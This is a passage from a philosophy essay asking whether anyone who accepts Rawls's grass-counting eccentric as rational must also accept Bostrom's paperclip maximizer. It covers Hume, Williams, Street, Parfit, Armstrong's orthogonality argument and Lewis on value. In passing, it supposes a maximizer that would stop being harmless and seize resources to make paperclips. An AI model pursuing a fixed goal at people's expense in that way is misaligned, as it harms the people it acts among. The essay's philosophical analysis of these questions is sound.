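# Whether accepting coherent human eccentrics as rational commits one to a rational paperclip maximizer

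## What is a coherent eccentric, and what is a paperclip maximizer?

Philosophers who study practical reason ask what it takes to want, plan and act rationally. Nearly all of them agree that a person can pursue an aim irrationally, by picking means that will not work or by making plans that conflict with one another. They disagree about whether the aim itself can be irrational. Suppose someone pursues a pointless aim efficiently, knows every relevant fact and has no other attitude that conflicts with the aim. Some philosophers hold that this person has made no mistake of any kind, while others hold that the aim itself is a mistake.

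The dispute concerns final ends, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. Philosophers often discuss it using invented characters, such as a man who counts blades of grass and a machine whose only final end is paperclips. They disagree about whether anyone who calls the man rational must say the same of the machine, and whether anyone who calls the man irrational has equally good grounds for calling the machine irrational.

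### The man and the machine

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999) describes a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls expects people to look for a hidden explanation and suggests one himself. The man may be neurotic, may have come to dislike company early in life, and may count grass to avoid other people. Rawls then stipulates that the man simply enjoys counting and nothing else by nature, and that there is no feasible way to change him. Given those stipulations, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for the man.

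The paperclip maximizer appears in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), a paper on what very capable artificial agents might want. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, finds it easy to imagine an artificial intelligence whose single basic goal is, for example, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible in its "future lightcone", the region of space and time that its actions could ever affect. The sand-counter is more like Rawls's man, but later writers took up the paperclip version.

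A paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial agent whose only final end is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It values money, factories and its own survival only as means to more paperclips. Bostrom wrote of goals that programmers set, but developers of present-day AI systems mostly train them instead of writing goals in by hand. In training, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings until its behaviour scores well on some measure. The machine in this report gets its end through training, on the assumption, for now, that training can produce an end at all.

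A coherent eccentric is an imagined agent with a bizarre final end, no false beliefs bearing on that end, and no conflict among its attitudes. The grass-counter is the standard human example, though whether he qualifies depends on how strictly one defines "coherent" and "fully informed".

### What coherence and full information require

Coherence depends on how a person's attitudes fit together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. He could coherently hold any two of these beliefs, but not all three.

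Intentions can also be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls an agent incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. A traveller bound for Alaska who thinks flying is one of several ways to get there can decline to fly without being incoherent. A new student who intends to earn a doctorate need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork. But the grass-counter is incoherent if he intends to finish the north lawn by dusk, believes that he will finish only if he decides to start now, and has no intention of starting.

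An agent's attitudes can also fit together only in part. Imagine a smoker whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, intends to have a cigarette and so intends to light one. Lighting it serves his intention to smoke, but that intention conflicts with his desires taken as a whole. A coherent eccentric's means, intentions and desires must all fit together. Rawls also requires an ordering of plans. Given any two, the agent can work out which he prefers or whether he is indifferent, and his preferences are transitive, so if he prefers lawns to parks and parks to meadows, he also prefers lawns to meadows. Once he has settled on a plan, he can keep to it despite passing temptations.

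These requirements place almost no restrictions on what an agent may want. A person can coherently count grass or plan a massacre. The one exception in Rawls's list is his rule that a rational person does not favour one moment of his life over another merely because of when it comes. Philosophers who want coherence to be purely a matter of fit will have to leave this rule out or argue that it follows from something else.

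Rawls adapts his account of full information from Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher. The rational plan for a person is the one he would choose, among those consistent with the principles of rational choice, if he made no errors of reasoning, knew accurately and completely what each plan would lead to, had no misconceptions about what he really wanted, and had imagined what it would be like to carry each plan out. This imagined correction of an agent's attitudes by full information and careful reflection is called idealization. Nobody is ever in that position, and Rawls accepts that a real person may reasonably stop deliberating once the likely benefit of further thought no longer justifies the time and effort.

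Idealization can remove some aims. A mathematician trying to prove that pi is an algebraic number (a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients) will stop on learning that it isn't. Other desires come from accidental associations, sweeping generalizations, or an overreaction to some early deprivation, and these may or may not lose their appeal once the person sees where they came from. Rawls allows that a desire with an unfortunate history can still fit into a rational plan and even improve it, and in that case he counts the desire as perfectly rational. So the grass-counter is rational by this standard if he understands how he came to love counting, has imagined the other lives open to him, and still wants to count.

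### What such cases test

Real eccentrics make poor test cases because they usually have some other problem besides an odd goal. A man who counts grass may falsely believe that the total will predict the stock market, or he may long to be at home with his children instead. We can criticize him in either case without deciding whether counting grass is a sensible thing to want. A philosopher can isolate that question by imagining a grass counter with no such false belief or conflicting desire. If he still seems irrational, being coherent and informed is not enough for rationality, but if he no longer does, it may be.

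Rawls held that people generally come to prefer more complex activities, which draw on more of their developed abilities. He called this tendency the Aristotelian Principle and regarded it as a fact of human psychology. To show that his definition of a person's good would survive even if the principle were false of some people, he imagined a man of unusual talent who would still rather count grass. The example therefore concerns what is good for the man and which plan is rational for him, and Rawls does not claim that counting grass is worth doing.

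Subjectivism is the view that an agent's reasons depend on its own desires or values, usually as they would be after idealization. Objectivism is the view that some reasons hold whatever the agent desires or would desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do it by pressing a button. His intention to press it fits perfectly with everything else in his mind. He ought to press it if what people ought to do depends on their strongest desires, but presumably not if it depends on what is of value independently of anyone's desires.

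Most people recoil from the first answer, but they may be reacting to the deaths rather than to any failure of reason in the madman. The grass-counter is a clearer test because he hurts nobody.

Idealization matters in the definition of subjectivism because desires often rest on mistakes. A woman who wants a gin and tonic might believe that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Her intention to mix the contents with tonic and drink it fits her beliefs, but a subjectivist can hold that she has no reason to do so, because the drink would not give her what she wants. Correcting her belief would not change her desire for gin. A subjectivist treats that desire as the source of her reasons, while an objectivist can still ask whether it is worth having.

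Two further views complicate the division. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivists hold that what people believe, desire or choose determines whether their judgments about what they ought to do are correct, and that no prior normative reality does. This puts many of them close to subjectivism. Constitutivists hold that some norms or ends bind every agent simply because it is an agent. They can agree that reasons come from agents themselves and still deny that a coherent agent may want just anything.

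### Three kinds of rationality

Much of the disagreement over eccentrics comes from using the word "rational" for different things. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. It is roughly what Bostrom means by "intelligence", which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. A person can be structurally rational without being instrumentally rational, since someone with perfectly coherent attitudes may still plan badly.

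Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for and against final ends. Way (2022), in a review of Alex Worsnip's book on coherence, *Fitting Things Together*, gives the examples of believing what one's evidence supports and making sensible decisions. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?*, defend the view that structural rationality (coherence) and substantive rationality (reasonableness) are deeply distinct. Other philosophers think that only one of the two is rationality proper, so someone who says without qualification that the grass-counter "is rational" may agree with Rawls or may only be using the word differently.

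The grass-counter does well by the first two standards. He uses his talent for mathematics to earn the income his counting requires, which is good means-ends reasoning. His beliefs are consistent, his preferences are in order, and he intends to do what he thinks he must to get his lawns counted. He mostly meets the third standard too, because he believes what his evidence supports. The only remaining criticism is that he gives his life to a total nobody needs. An objectivist who thinks there is no good reason to do this, or much better reason to do something else, will say that he responds badly to reasons here, and is therefore substantively irrational, though instrumentally and structurally rational.

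That verdict depends on objectivism. Subjectivists can accept the same definition of substantive rationality and still judge him substantively rational, because they think his reasons come from his own idealized desires, which favour counting.

Derek Parfit describes a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future except its Tuesdays. He would rather face great suffering on a coming Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, although he minds pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. His indifference is a bare fact about him. Bostrom borrows the example to distinguish intelligence from rationality. Parfit judges the hedonist irrational, but Sharon Street has defended him, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to her paper.

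### One strange want among many, and one want alone

Apart from his hobby, the grass-counter is much like other people. He has a body that hurts and gets tired. He was once a child, so it made sense for Rawls to wonder whether something had gone wrong in his early life. He takes paid work, presumably because he has to eat. Rawls first writes that the man's good is counting grass, then corrects himself and writes that his good depends on a plan in which counting has "an especially prominent place". Such a plan leaves room for other ends, whereas the maximizer values everything except paperclips only as a means to making them.

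Bostrom illustrates how large this difference might be by asking readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster". The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because people compare them with other humans they know. Their brains would show the same layered cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. The grass-counter belongs in that cluster too, close to Arendt and Hill. An intelligent alien would presumably lie further out, but evolution would probably have given it some concern with food, injury or offspring. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

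His evidence for the tight cluster is largely anatomical, and he concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can greatly affect how a brain works. His claim about artificial minds, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He does not claim that every combination would be easy to build in practice.

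Still, if the picture is even roughly right, the man and the machine differ in ways that a shared label like "coherent eccentric" can hide. Instrumental skill and coherence apply to both fairly easily, because neither definition mentions what kind of mind the agent has. The information requirement is harder to apply to the machine, because Rawls wants the agent to review what it would be like to carry out each plan. The grass-counter can do this by picturing a long afternoon on a lawn, but the machine can't if it has no experiences.

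Pleasure raises a similar difficulty. Rawls's man enjoys counting, but the better reading is that he also wants to count for its own sake, since Rawls calls counting the end that regulates his days. If he counted only for the enjoyment, he would be pursuing an ordinary end in an unusual way. Even on the better reading, his enjoyment may be a large part of why he seems reasonable, and the maximizer is not described as enjoying anything.

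According to the transfer argument, whatever makes the human eccentric rational makes the paperclip maximizer rational too. If the man is rational only because he is coherent and informed, the argument is hard to resist, because anyone can stipulate that the machine is both. But if people accept him partly because counting gives him pleasure, or because they recognize a person much like themselves with one odd taste, accepting him does not yet commit them to accepting the machine. Whether an objectivist's criticism of the man extends to the machine likewise depends on its grounds. The principle that nobody has reason to multiply trivial things for their own sake applies to paperclips as well as to blades of grass, but the complaint that the man is wasting his one human life, with all the friendship and variety it could have held, does not apply to an agent that never had such a life.

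## What do subjectivists concede about human eccentrics?

Philosophers who accept the grass-counter concede different things about him. Some say only that he is coherent, and so has no structural fault. Others say he has most reason to count grass, meaning that his reasons for counting outweigh his reasons for doing anything else. A philosopher can also say counting is good for him, or that nobody can correctly say he ought to do anything else.

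Each of these claims leaves the grass-counter's critics with less to say than the one before, but accepting one does not always commit someone to the others. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may have most reason to do so even though it is terrible for him. Someone who thinks there are no reasons will agree that nobody can correctly tell the grass-counter he has reason to stop, but will also deny that he has any reason to continue.

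Objectivists can grant the man's coherence too, so subjectivists take on a distinctive cost only when they go beyond that.

### Hume on preferences, Williams on reasons

Discussions of this kind usually begin with David Hume, who wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Hume thought that reason discovers what is true and false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thought a preference represents nothing, so it cannot be false or contrary to reason. If a man wants a drink because he wrongly believes that the bottle holds wine, or takes useless steps to get it, Hume would say that only his judgment is mistaken.

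Hume grants less than people tend to assume to the man who would sacrifice the world to save his finger. He never says that the man has a reason to save it, and his argument implies that a preference can't agree with reason any more than it can conflict with it. In the same passage, Hume says that preferring what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater good isn't contrary to reason either, so he plainly doesn't think that satisfying a preference must be good for the person who has it. He can still criticize the man morally, because he thought that moral judgments come from feeling, and people with ordinary human sympathies will have strong feelings about someone who would make that choice.

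Hume concedes almost as little as possible. In one respect, though, he is more permissive than modern accounts of structural rationality. He doesn't think it is contrary to reason to knowingly choose what one judges to be worse, while many philosophers today would call that a structural fault.

Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century British philosopher, made a claim about reasons instead. In "Internal and External Reasons", reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. These motives include loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response as well as desires, and deliberation can include correcting false beliefs and using the imagination. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. In Williams's telling, Owen's father insists that Owen has a reason to join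 the army because the men of the family have always been soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, so Williams concludes that he has no such reason.

The grass-counter's sister might likewise insist that he has a reason to make friends. On Williams's account, she is wrong unless something he already cares about would lead him towards friendship once he had thought it through. This limits what reasons he can have, and doesn't by itself show that he has *most* reason to count grass. But if he cares about counting far more than anything else, little could outweigh it.

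Williams says that we can still call such a person inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, or say that things would be nicer if he had different motives. So the sister can call her brother selfish for never visiting, but she can't say he is ignoring a reason he has to visit unless visiting connects with something he cares about. Williams's condition on reasons also doesn't settle whether a life of counting is good for the man.

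### Rawls on the man's good

Rawls writes that his definition "forces us to admit" that counting is the grass-counter's good, because it defines a person's good by the plan that is rational for that person. A critic can fault a plan only by showing that it breaks one of the principles of rational choice, or that the person would not pursue it if he assessed his prospects carefully and with full knowledge, and neither criticism works against the grass-counter.

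This also limits what the man's friends can advise him to do. On Rawls's account, people who ask for advice want to know what is best for them, and an adviser takes up their standpoint, as one climber does when advising another about a difficult pitch. If the grass-counter asks a friend how to spend the summer, good advice will be about counting grass.

But Rawls would reject the further claim that nobody can correctly say the man ought to do otherwise. His notion of "good" is morally neutral. We can call someone a good assassin without approving of assassination, and Rawls says the concept of rationality alone is not an adequate basis for the concept of right. He derives principles of justice separately and requires rational plans to be consistent with them. If the man could reach the best lawns only by cheating somebody, Rawls could say he ought to leave them alone, however much he would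 enjoy them.

Rawls thinks we especially praise friendship, knowledge and the making of beautiful things because one person's pursuit of them tends to benefit others as well. Counting blades of grass benefits nobody else, so Rawls can call it good for the man without thinking it deserves praise.

Rawls's verdict relies heavily on the stipulations that the man enjoys nothing but counting and that nobody can feasibly change him. Suppose instead that a few months of lessons would teach him to enjoy music. Rawls thinks that deliberation should shape our later wants as well as serve our present ones, so that our wants combine well. On that view, the man's rational plan might well begin with the lessons.

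Or suppose the man gets no pleasure from counting and just has a strong, settled urge to do it. Rawls gives no verdict on this man. We could still ask whether he would choose to go on counting if he were fully informed, but we could no longer cite pleasure, the most obvious explanation of why he would.

Rawls suggests that the man may be neurotic and count blades of grass to avoid people. In that case he wants something fairly common, so Rawls has to set this hypothesis aside to keep the case strange. Rawls never claims that the man would look sensible to anyone who got to know him, and he calls the case "fanciful".

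### Street's two routes

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, concedes more than any other subjectivist. She published "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" in 2009. As a constructivist, she holds that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from that agent's own values. Her view implies that if the Roman emperor Caligula valued torturing people for fun, and had no confusion or false beliefs, he would have reason to torture them.

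Other people's values can give those people every reason to stop him. But if no truths about reasons hold independently of what agents value, nobody can correctly tell Caligula that he has more reason to spare his victims. So if "ought" means "has most reason to", Street also has to accept that nobody can correctly say he ought to do otherwise. (An expressivist, who thinks that a speaker who says "he ought to stop" is expressing her own norms, can still say it.)

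One can accept an eccentric as rational on two quite different grounds, and Street uses both. One is the principle that reasons come from the agent's own values. Anyone who holds this principle can judge an eccentric without knowing what his life is like, as long as they know what he values and that he is coherent and informed.

Critics can reverse this argument by treating its conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. Parfit counted it against subjectivism that subjectivists could not call his Tuesday-indifferent hedonist irrational. Street can reply by insisting on the principle. She can also question whether the man is irrational, which she does by imagining him in detail. An eccentric who sounds absurd in one sentence may seem less odd once we know more about him, and the principle then no longer has an absurd consequence.

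A simple version of the principle treats an agent who wants to count grass and enjoys it the same as one who wants it equally and feels nothing. Someone who accepted the grass-counter as rational after imagining a contented man on a sunny lawn may well see an important difference between the two. The transfer argument therefore puts more pressure on people who rely on the principle.

Rawls derives his verdict from a general definition, but he applies it to a man whose pleasure the reader can easily understand.

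### Indy's Tuesdays

Parfit's hedonist is a harder case for subjectivists than the grass-counter because he chooses great suffering for himself. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* spells out the usual reaction, which is that a fully rational man would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and would start caring equally about pain on every day.

Street begins her defence by asking what this hedonist is like. The philosopher Richard Chappell goes through her two interpretations and proposes another in his blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*.

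Parfit's man is indifferent only to pain on *future* Tuesdays. Once Tuesday begins, he minds the pain and regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later selves then work against each other. On Monday he plots to make sure that his Tuesday self suffers, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. Chappell comments that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday. A reader who objects to the plan may therefore be objecting to Monday's man being cruel to Tuesday's, which would be a moral complaint rather than a charge of irrationality. It is also doubtful that someone who works against himself every week is a coherent eccentric.

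Street's character Indy avoids this difficulty because his attitude to Tuesday pain is the same every day. A bizarre evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle that leaves him detached from pain on Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He has the sensation but stays emotionally calm, so he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. He is just as calm when he looks ahead to a Tuesday pain or back on one. Indy schedules his operation for a Tuesday, which no longer seems mad, because anyone who had something close to natural anaesthesia one day a week would do the same.

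Chappell objects that Indy's indifference has nothing to do with Tuesdays as such. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he might notice one day that he had stopped minding his pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. His Tuesday pains feel different from his Wednesday pains, and his preferences may be based on that difference. If so, he has the ordinary preference for having pain when it won't make him suffer.

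Chappell argues that a proper test has to keep everything the same except the day. He imagines a man whose psychology does not vary through the week and who is indifferent to Tuesday pain because it falls on a Tuesday. If this man mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, his pain will be as agonizing as it is on any other day.

### The choice Chappell offers

Chappell then describes a choice between two sessions on an experience machine, an imagined device that can give a person any experience. In one, the operators give the man the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday. They make sure he can't detach himself from it, if necessary by brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday. In the other, they inflict only moderate suffering on Wednesday.

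Someone who is genuinely indifferent to future Tuesdays will by definition choose the intense suffering on Tuesday. Indy's choice is less clear, and Chappell thinks either answer is bad for Street. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sanely minimizing his suffering, but then he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and merely had a quirk that usually spared him from it. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts agony because it falls on a Tuesday, and he no longer looks reasonable.

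This seems right as a criticism of Indy. He looked sensible only because choosing a Tuesday also meant avoiding suffering, and the machine separates the two. An objectivist could have accepted the original Indy too, since someone who thinks everybody has reason to avoid suffering can advise him to have his operation on the day when he won't suffer. The example would therefore have done little to favour subjectivism over objectivism, even if nobody had found a flaw in it.

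Readers can make sense of Rawls's grass-counter by supposing that he is hiding from other people, just as they can make sense of Street's Indy by supposing that his Tuesday pains don't bother him. In both cases the extra detail replaces a bizarre end with a familiar one. Perhaps not all detailed imagining does this, but when an eccentric starts to look reasonable, it is worth checking that he still has the end that made him eccentric.

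Chappell's choice does less damage to Street's principle. If Indy chooses the agony on Tuesday, Chappell relies on intuition to call him irrational, writing that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays is "(intuitively) as irrational as ever". He offers no separate argument that the day a pain occurs cannot matter to a rational agent. A reader who commented on the post agreed that Chappell's version of the man seems irrational, but was also filling in details that Chappell had left open, and suspected that careful thought might rule those details out.

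### Must a subjectivist accept the agony?

Some subjectivists can agree with Chappell that the man has a reason to avoid the worse pain. They disagree with Street about which of a person's desires give him reasons now, as Shemmer (2020) explains in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. Shemmer imagines a careless young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock without a rope. A fall could disable him, and he would then curse his younger self for the rest of his life. When he is told this, he says he couldn't care less. "Currentists" hold that only a person's present desires give him reasons that don't derive from his other reasons. If the mountaineer truly has no present desire that bears on his future, a currentist will say that his future pain gives him no reason to be careful.

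Shemmer counts both Williams and Street as currentists, though he admits that many of the writers on his list never discuss the issue explicitly and that it can be hard to tell.

David Sobel, another subjectivist, disagrees with them. He argues that agony by definition involves disliking what one feels, and that disliking is a kind of desire. Anyone who will be in agony will therefore have a reason to stop it. Sobel adds the principle that if a person will later have a reason to get something, rationality gives him a reason now to help bring it about. Together these claims give the mountaineer a reason to use a rope.

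They also give Parfit's hedonist a reason not to schedule his operation for a Tuesday. The same goes for the man considering Chappell's machine. Once he is strapped in and convinced that it is Wednesday, he will hate what he feels, and on Sobel's view that future hatred gives him a reason now. This reason may not be decisive, because he also has a present aversion to pain on Wednesdays and none to pain on Tuesdays. But Sobel can say that the man would be ignoring a reason that comes from the man's own desires.

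Shemmer doubts that Sobel is entitled to his principle. Sobel defends it by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns. But currentists dispute whether a person's future concerns should count alongside his present ones, so the defence is circular. Sobel also points out that the person who will suffer is the same person who is choosing now. Shemmer replies that the birthday he will have in ten years is his own too, but that this gives him no reason to celebrate it today. He gives the example of a man who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. The man sees nothing wrong with such a life but feels no attraction to it now, and it seems odd to say that he must start working towards it.

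Shemmer thinks that future reasons only sometimes count now. People are often wrong about what they currently care about, so they have reason to keep their attitudes towards the future fairly stable. How stable they should be varies from person to person.

This dispute makes no difference to the grass-counter as long as he will go on wanting to count, because his present and future desires then favour the same plan. If at sixty he will wish that he had married, Sobel will say that he has some reason to stop counting now, whereas a currentist will say that he has such a reason only if something he wants today supports it.

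### What the principle loses without Indy

A subjectivist who relies on the principle can reach her verdict without Indy. If reasons come from an agent's present values, and a coherent, informed man's present values favour agony on Tuesday over a milder pain on Wednesday, then he has most reason to choose the agony. Indy was supposed to make this conclusion easier to accept. Without him, the subjectivist must either accept it about a man who really will suffer, or adopt something like Sobel's view and explain why future desires count.

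How much that weakens her position depends on why she believes the principle. Rawls tests his theory of the good partly by checking whether its conclusions match our considered convictions. A subjectivist who defends her principle this way has to treat a strong contrary conviction as evidence against it, though her other evidence may outweigh that conviction. Street has other support for the principle, including her evolutionary argument against realism, which is the view that there are truths about reasons independent of anyone's attitudes. If that argument succeeds, she can reasonably trust the principle over a reaction to one very unusual man.

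The grass-counter is a much easier case for a subjectivist. The man on Chappell's machine is so hard to accept because he will be in agony and will want it to stop. The grass-counter spends his days doing the one thing he enjoys, so a subjectivist can say that he has most reason to do it without explaining away anyone's pain.

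## Does the concession extend from the human to the machine?

If the grass-counter is rational and the paperclip maximizer is not, some difference between them must explain why. According to the transfer argument, no difference does. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A coherent eccentric such as the grass-counter is rational in pursuing his end.
2. He is rational only because his attitudes are coherent and he is fully informed, so any agent that meets the same test is rational in pursuing its end.
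3. A paperclip maximizer could meet the test.
4. So a paperclip maximizer could be rational in pursuing paperclips.

The conclusion follows as long as "rational" means the same thing throughout. But someone can accept step 1, a verdict on one man, without accepting step 2, a general explanation of that verdict. Similarly, a doctor can agree that a patient recovered after taking a pill and spending a month in bed without agreeing that the pill alone would have cured him. The grass-counter is coherent and informed, but he is also human, contented, harmless and easy to picture, and any of these may have influenced the verdict.

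Subjectivists such as Street don't face this gap, because they start from something like step 2 and derive step 1 from it. Anyone who starts from the man has to remove his other features one at a time to see whether he still seems rational.

### Could there be such a machine?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most detailed case for something like step 3 in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He argues that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, with two exceptions, neither of which covers wanting paperclips. One is for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, because an agent that wanted above all to become less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The other is for goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

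Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at achieving goals, which is close to instrumental rationality. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical construction that is in theory the best reward-maximizing agent and works with any reward signal. If someone can measure progress towards a goal, they can turn the measurement into a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue that goal. No computer could run AIXI, and even its computable versions need enormous resources. So Armstrong imagines giving an agent like AIXI the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent can succeed, such an AI is possible, even though the agent itself could not be built.

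The argument depends on that "if". Armstrong defends it by arguing that a doubter would have to believe that a society with vast resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail to build an efficient agent with the goal. The doubter would also have to believe that no course of reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evolutionary pressure could produce one. These claims are very hard to believe for a goal as simple as making paperclips.

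One item on Armstrong's list supports step 3 less than it seems to. He says the doubter must also think that a highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal itself, and he allows that the motivation might simply be a threat. People under a credible threat would make paperclips, but only as a means to survival, and step 3 needs an agent that has paperclips as its final end.

Armstrong gives another example that fits better, a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poor countries but has no wish to meet the people she saves. He suggests building an AI with a mind like hers, then replacing its goal of saving lives with maximizing the number of paperclips in the universe, while leaving its patience, knowledge and planning skill unchanged. He admits that this procedure is speculative. To get an agent smarter than any human, he proposes connecting a human-level AI that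 has this goal to an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the results of each course of action. The combined system could look up almost any fact relevant to making paperclips, which would also bring it much closer to being fully informed.

Armstrong says his arguments don't prove that people could build agents with almost any goal, though he thinks they make it more likely. Step 3 only requires that a coherent and informed maximizer could exist. Efficiency isn't quite the same as coherence, but an agent whose plans kept undoing one another would not be efficient for long. Rawls's demand that the agent imagine what each plan would be like is a bigger problem if the machine has no experiences. A defender of step 3 can reply that such a machine misses nothing by failing to imagine its possible futures, because none of them would feel like anything to it. Some philosophers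 also doubt that a trained machine would have ends at all, but if it would, step 3 looks secure. Anyone who accepts that the human eccentric is rational but denies that the maximizer is will probably have to attack step 2.

### Tying value to creatures like us

One way to do that is to say that an end is worth having only if creatures like us would care about it. David Lewis (1999) proposed a theory of this kind in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. He holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which are those in which we imagine it as fully as we can. To value something, on his account, is to desire to desire it. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, offers himself as an example. When he smoked, he often desired a cigarette but wanted to be rid of that desire, so he didn't value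 smoking.

If "we" means human beings in general, Lewis's theory excludes both the machine's end and the grass counter's. Few people who vividly imagined a universe full of paperclips or a lifetime of counting grass would come to want to want either.

We could make the group smaller. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, for Lewis, its size may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that at the limit a speaker may speak only for himself. The grass-counter could then truly say that counting is a value, but a maximizer that desired to desire paperclips could say the same about paperclips.

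A defender of Lewis might answer that we value people spending their lives on harmless things they love. The grass-counter does this and the maximizer doesn't, since it isn't described as loving anything and will stop being harmless when it runs short of metal. That does separate the two agents, but it separates them by enjoyment and harmlessness, so a human who loved torturing people would be grouped with the machine.

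The machine may be rational even if paperclips are worthless. Lewis had a separate theory of rational action. As Nolan describes it, agents are rational to the extent that they maximize expected value given their beliefs, where "value" measures how well an outcome serves the agent's own goals. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A maximizer that always chose the action with the highest expected number of paperclips would be fully rational by this standard. Lewis could therefore say that the machine rationally pursues a worthless end.

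Lewis connects value with motivation only conditionally. If something is a value, then someone who belongs to the relevant "we" and is in ideal conditions will value it. The machine does not belong to that "we" when humans are speaking, so its indifference to friendship or human life is no sign that it has reasoned badly or failed to imagine something.

López de Sa says that *The Simpsons* would no longer be funny if our sense of humour changed completely, and he thinks goodness works the same way. On his view, if engineers rewired every human to value paperclips, paperclips would be good. We could avoid that result by tying the word "good" to our actual dispositions, so that paperclips would stay worthless however we changed. Lewis denies that his theory quite implies that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but adds that "it comes too close for comfort". Tying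 "good" to our actual dispositions would keep our verdict steady, but the machine could tie its own evaluative words to its own actual dispositions.

### Requiring enjoyment

Someone might instead say that the grass-counter is rational because he enjoys counting. The maximizer, as Bostrom describes it, need not enjoy anything, so it would fail this test however coherent it was.

But people pursue many sensible ends without enjoying them. A woman may spend years getting a wrongly convicted stranger cleared, find the work miserable, and feel only tired when she succeeds. She isn't irrational, but she would be if pursuing an end rationally always required enjoying it, and so would many people who do their duty reluctantly.

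A supporter of the test could restrict it to pointless ends, on the grounds that the prisoner's release is worth something and a total of grass blades is not. This is reasonable, but a subjectivist can't argue this way, because the argument assumes that some ends are worth pursuing regardless of what the agent wants and that others need pleasure to make up for their lack of worth. Someone who accepts the grass-counter because pleasure makes up for that lack is an objectivist about ends and never held step 2.

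Some maximizers would also pass the test. Suppose engineers build a machine that does have experiences and gets intense pleasure from each new paperclip, so that it enjoys its work as much as the grass-counter enjoys his. If enjoyment is all that separates the man from the original machine, this one is rational. Many people will still hesitate to call it rational, perhaps because they are picturing what it would do to get the metal. They can check this by imagining a machine that makes a few paperclips a day from scrap and bothers nobody, which is much harder to distinguish from the grass-counter.

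So adding enjoyment to step 2 weakens the transfer argument, which then covers only machines that can enjoy things. Armstrong's argument doesn't help to answer whether any machine can, because that is a question about consciousness and his argument concerns only what an agent can achieve.

### Objecting that training imposed the end

A more natural complaint is that paperclips aren't really the machine's own end, because engineers trained it to want them, while the grass-counter's love of counting seems to be his own. We can test whether this matters by comparing four agents. Each is coherent and informed, and knows exactly how it came to have its end.

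The first of the four agents is a grass-counter by temperament. He was fascinated by lawns as soon as he could crawl, and nobody encouraged him. The second is a grass-counter whose parents gave him sweets and praise for counting from the week he was born, to see whether they could produce such a person. He no longer needs sweets to keep counting. The third is an alien whose ancestors attracted mates by stacking stones, and who now wants stacks of stones to exist for their own sake. The fourth is the machine, which began with no ends and acquired its love of paperclips through reward.

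None of the four chose its end. The man whose end comes from temperament owes it to genes and luck, and the alien owes its end to natural selection. So not having chosen to want paperclips can't be enough to disqualify the machine, because it would disqualify all four, and probably most humans too.

Unlike the other two, the conditioned man and the machine have ends that somebody else intended them to have. The man's parents treated him outrageously, but we can blame them without finding him irrational. If he now knows what they did, has considered other lives and still loves counting, it's hard to see what mistake he is making that the man who loves it by temperament avoids. Rawls was willing to call a desire with an unfortunate history perfectly rational.

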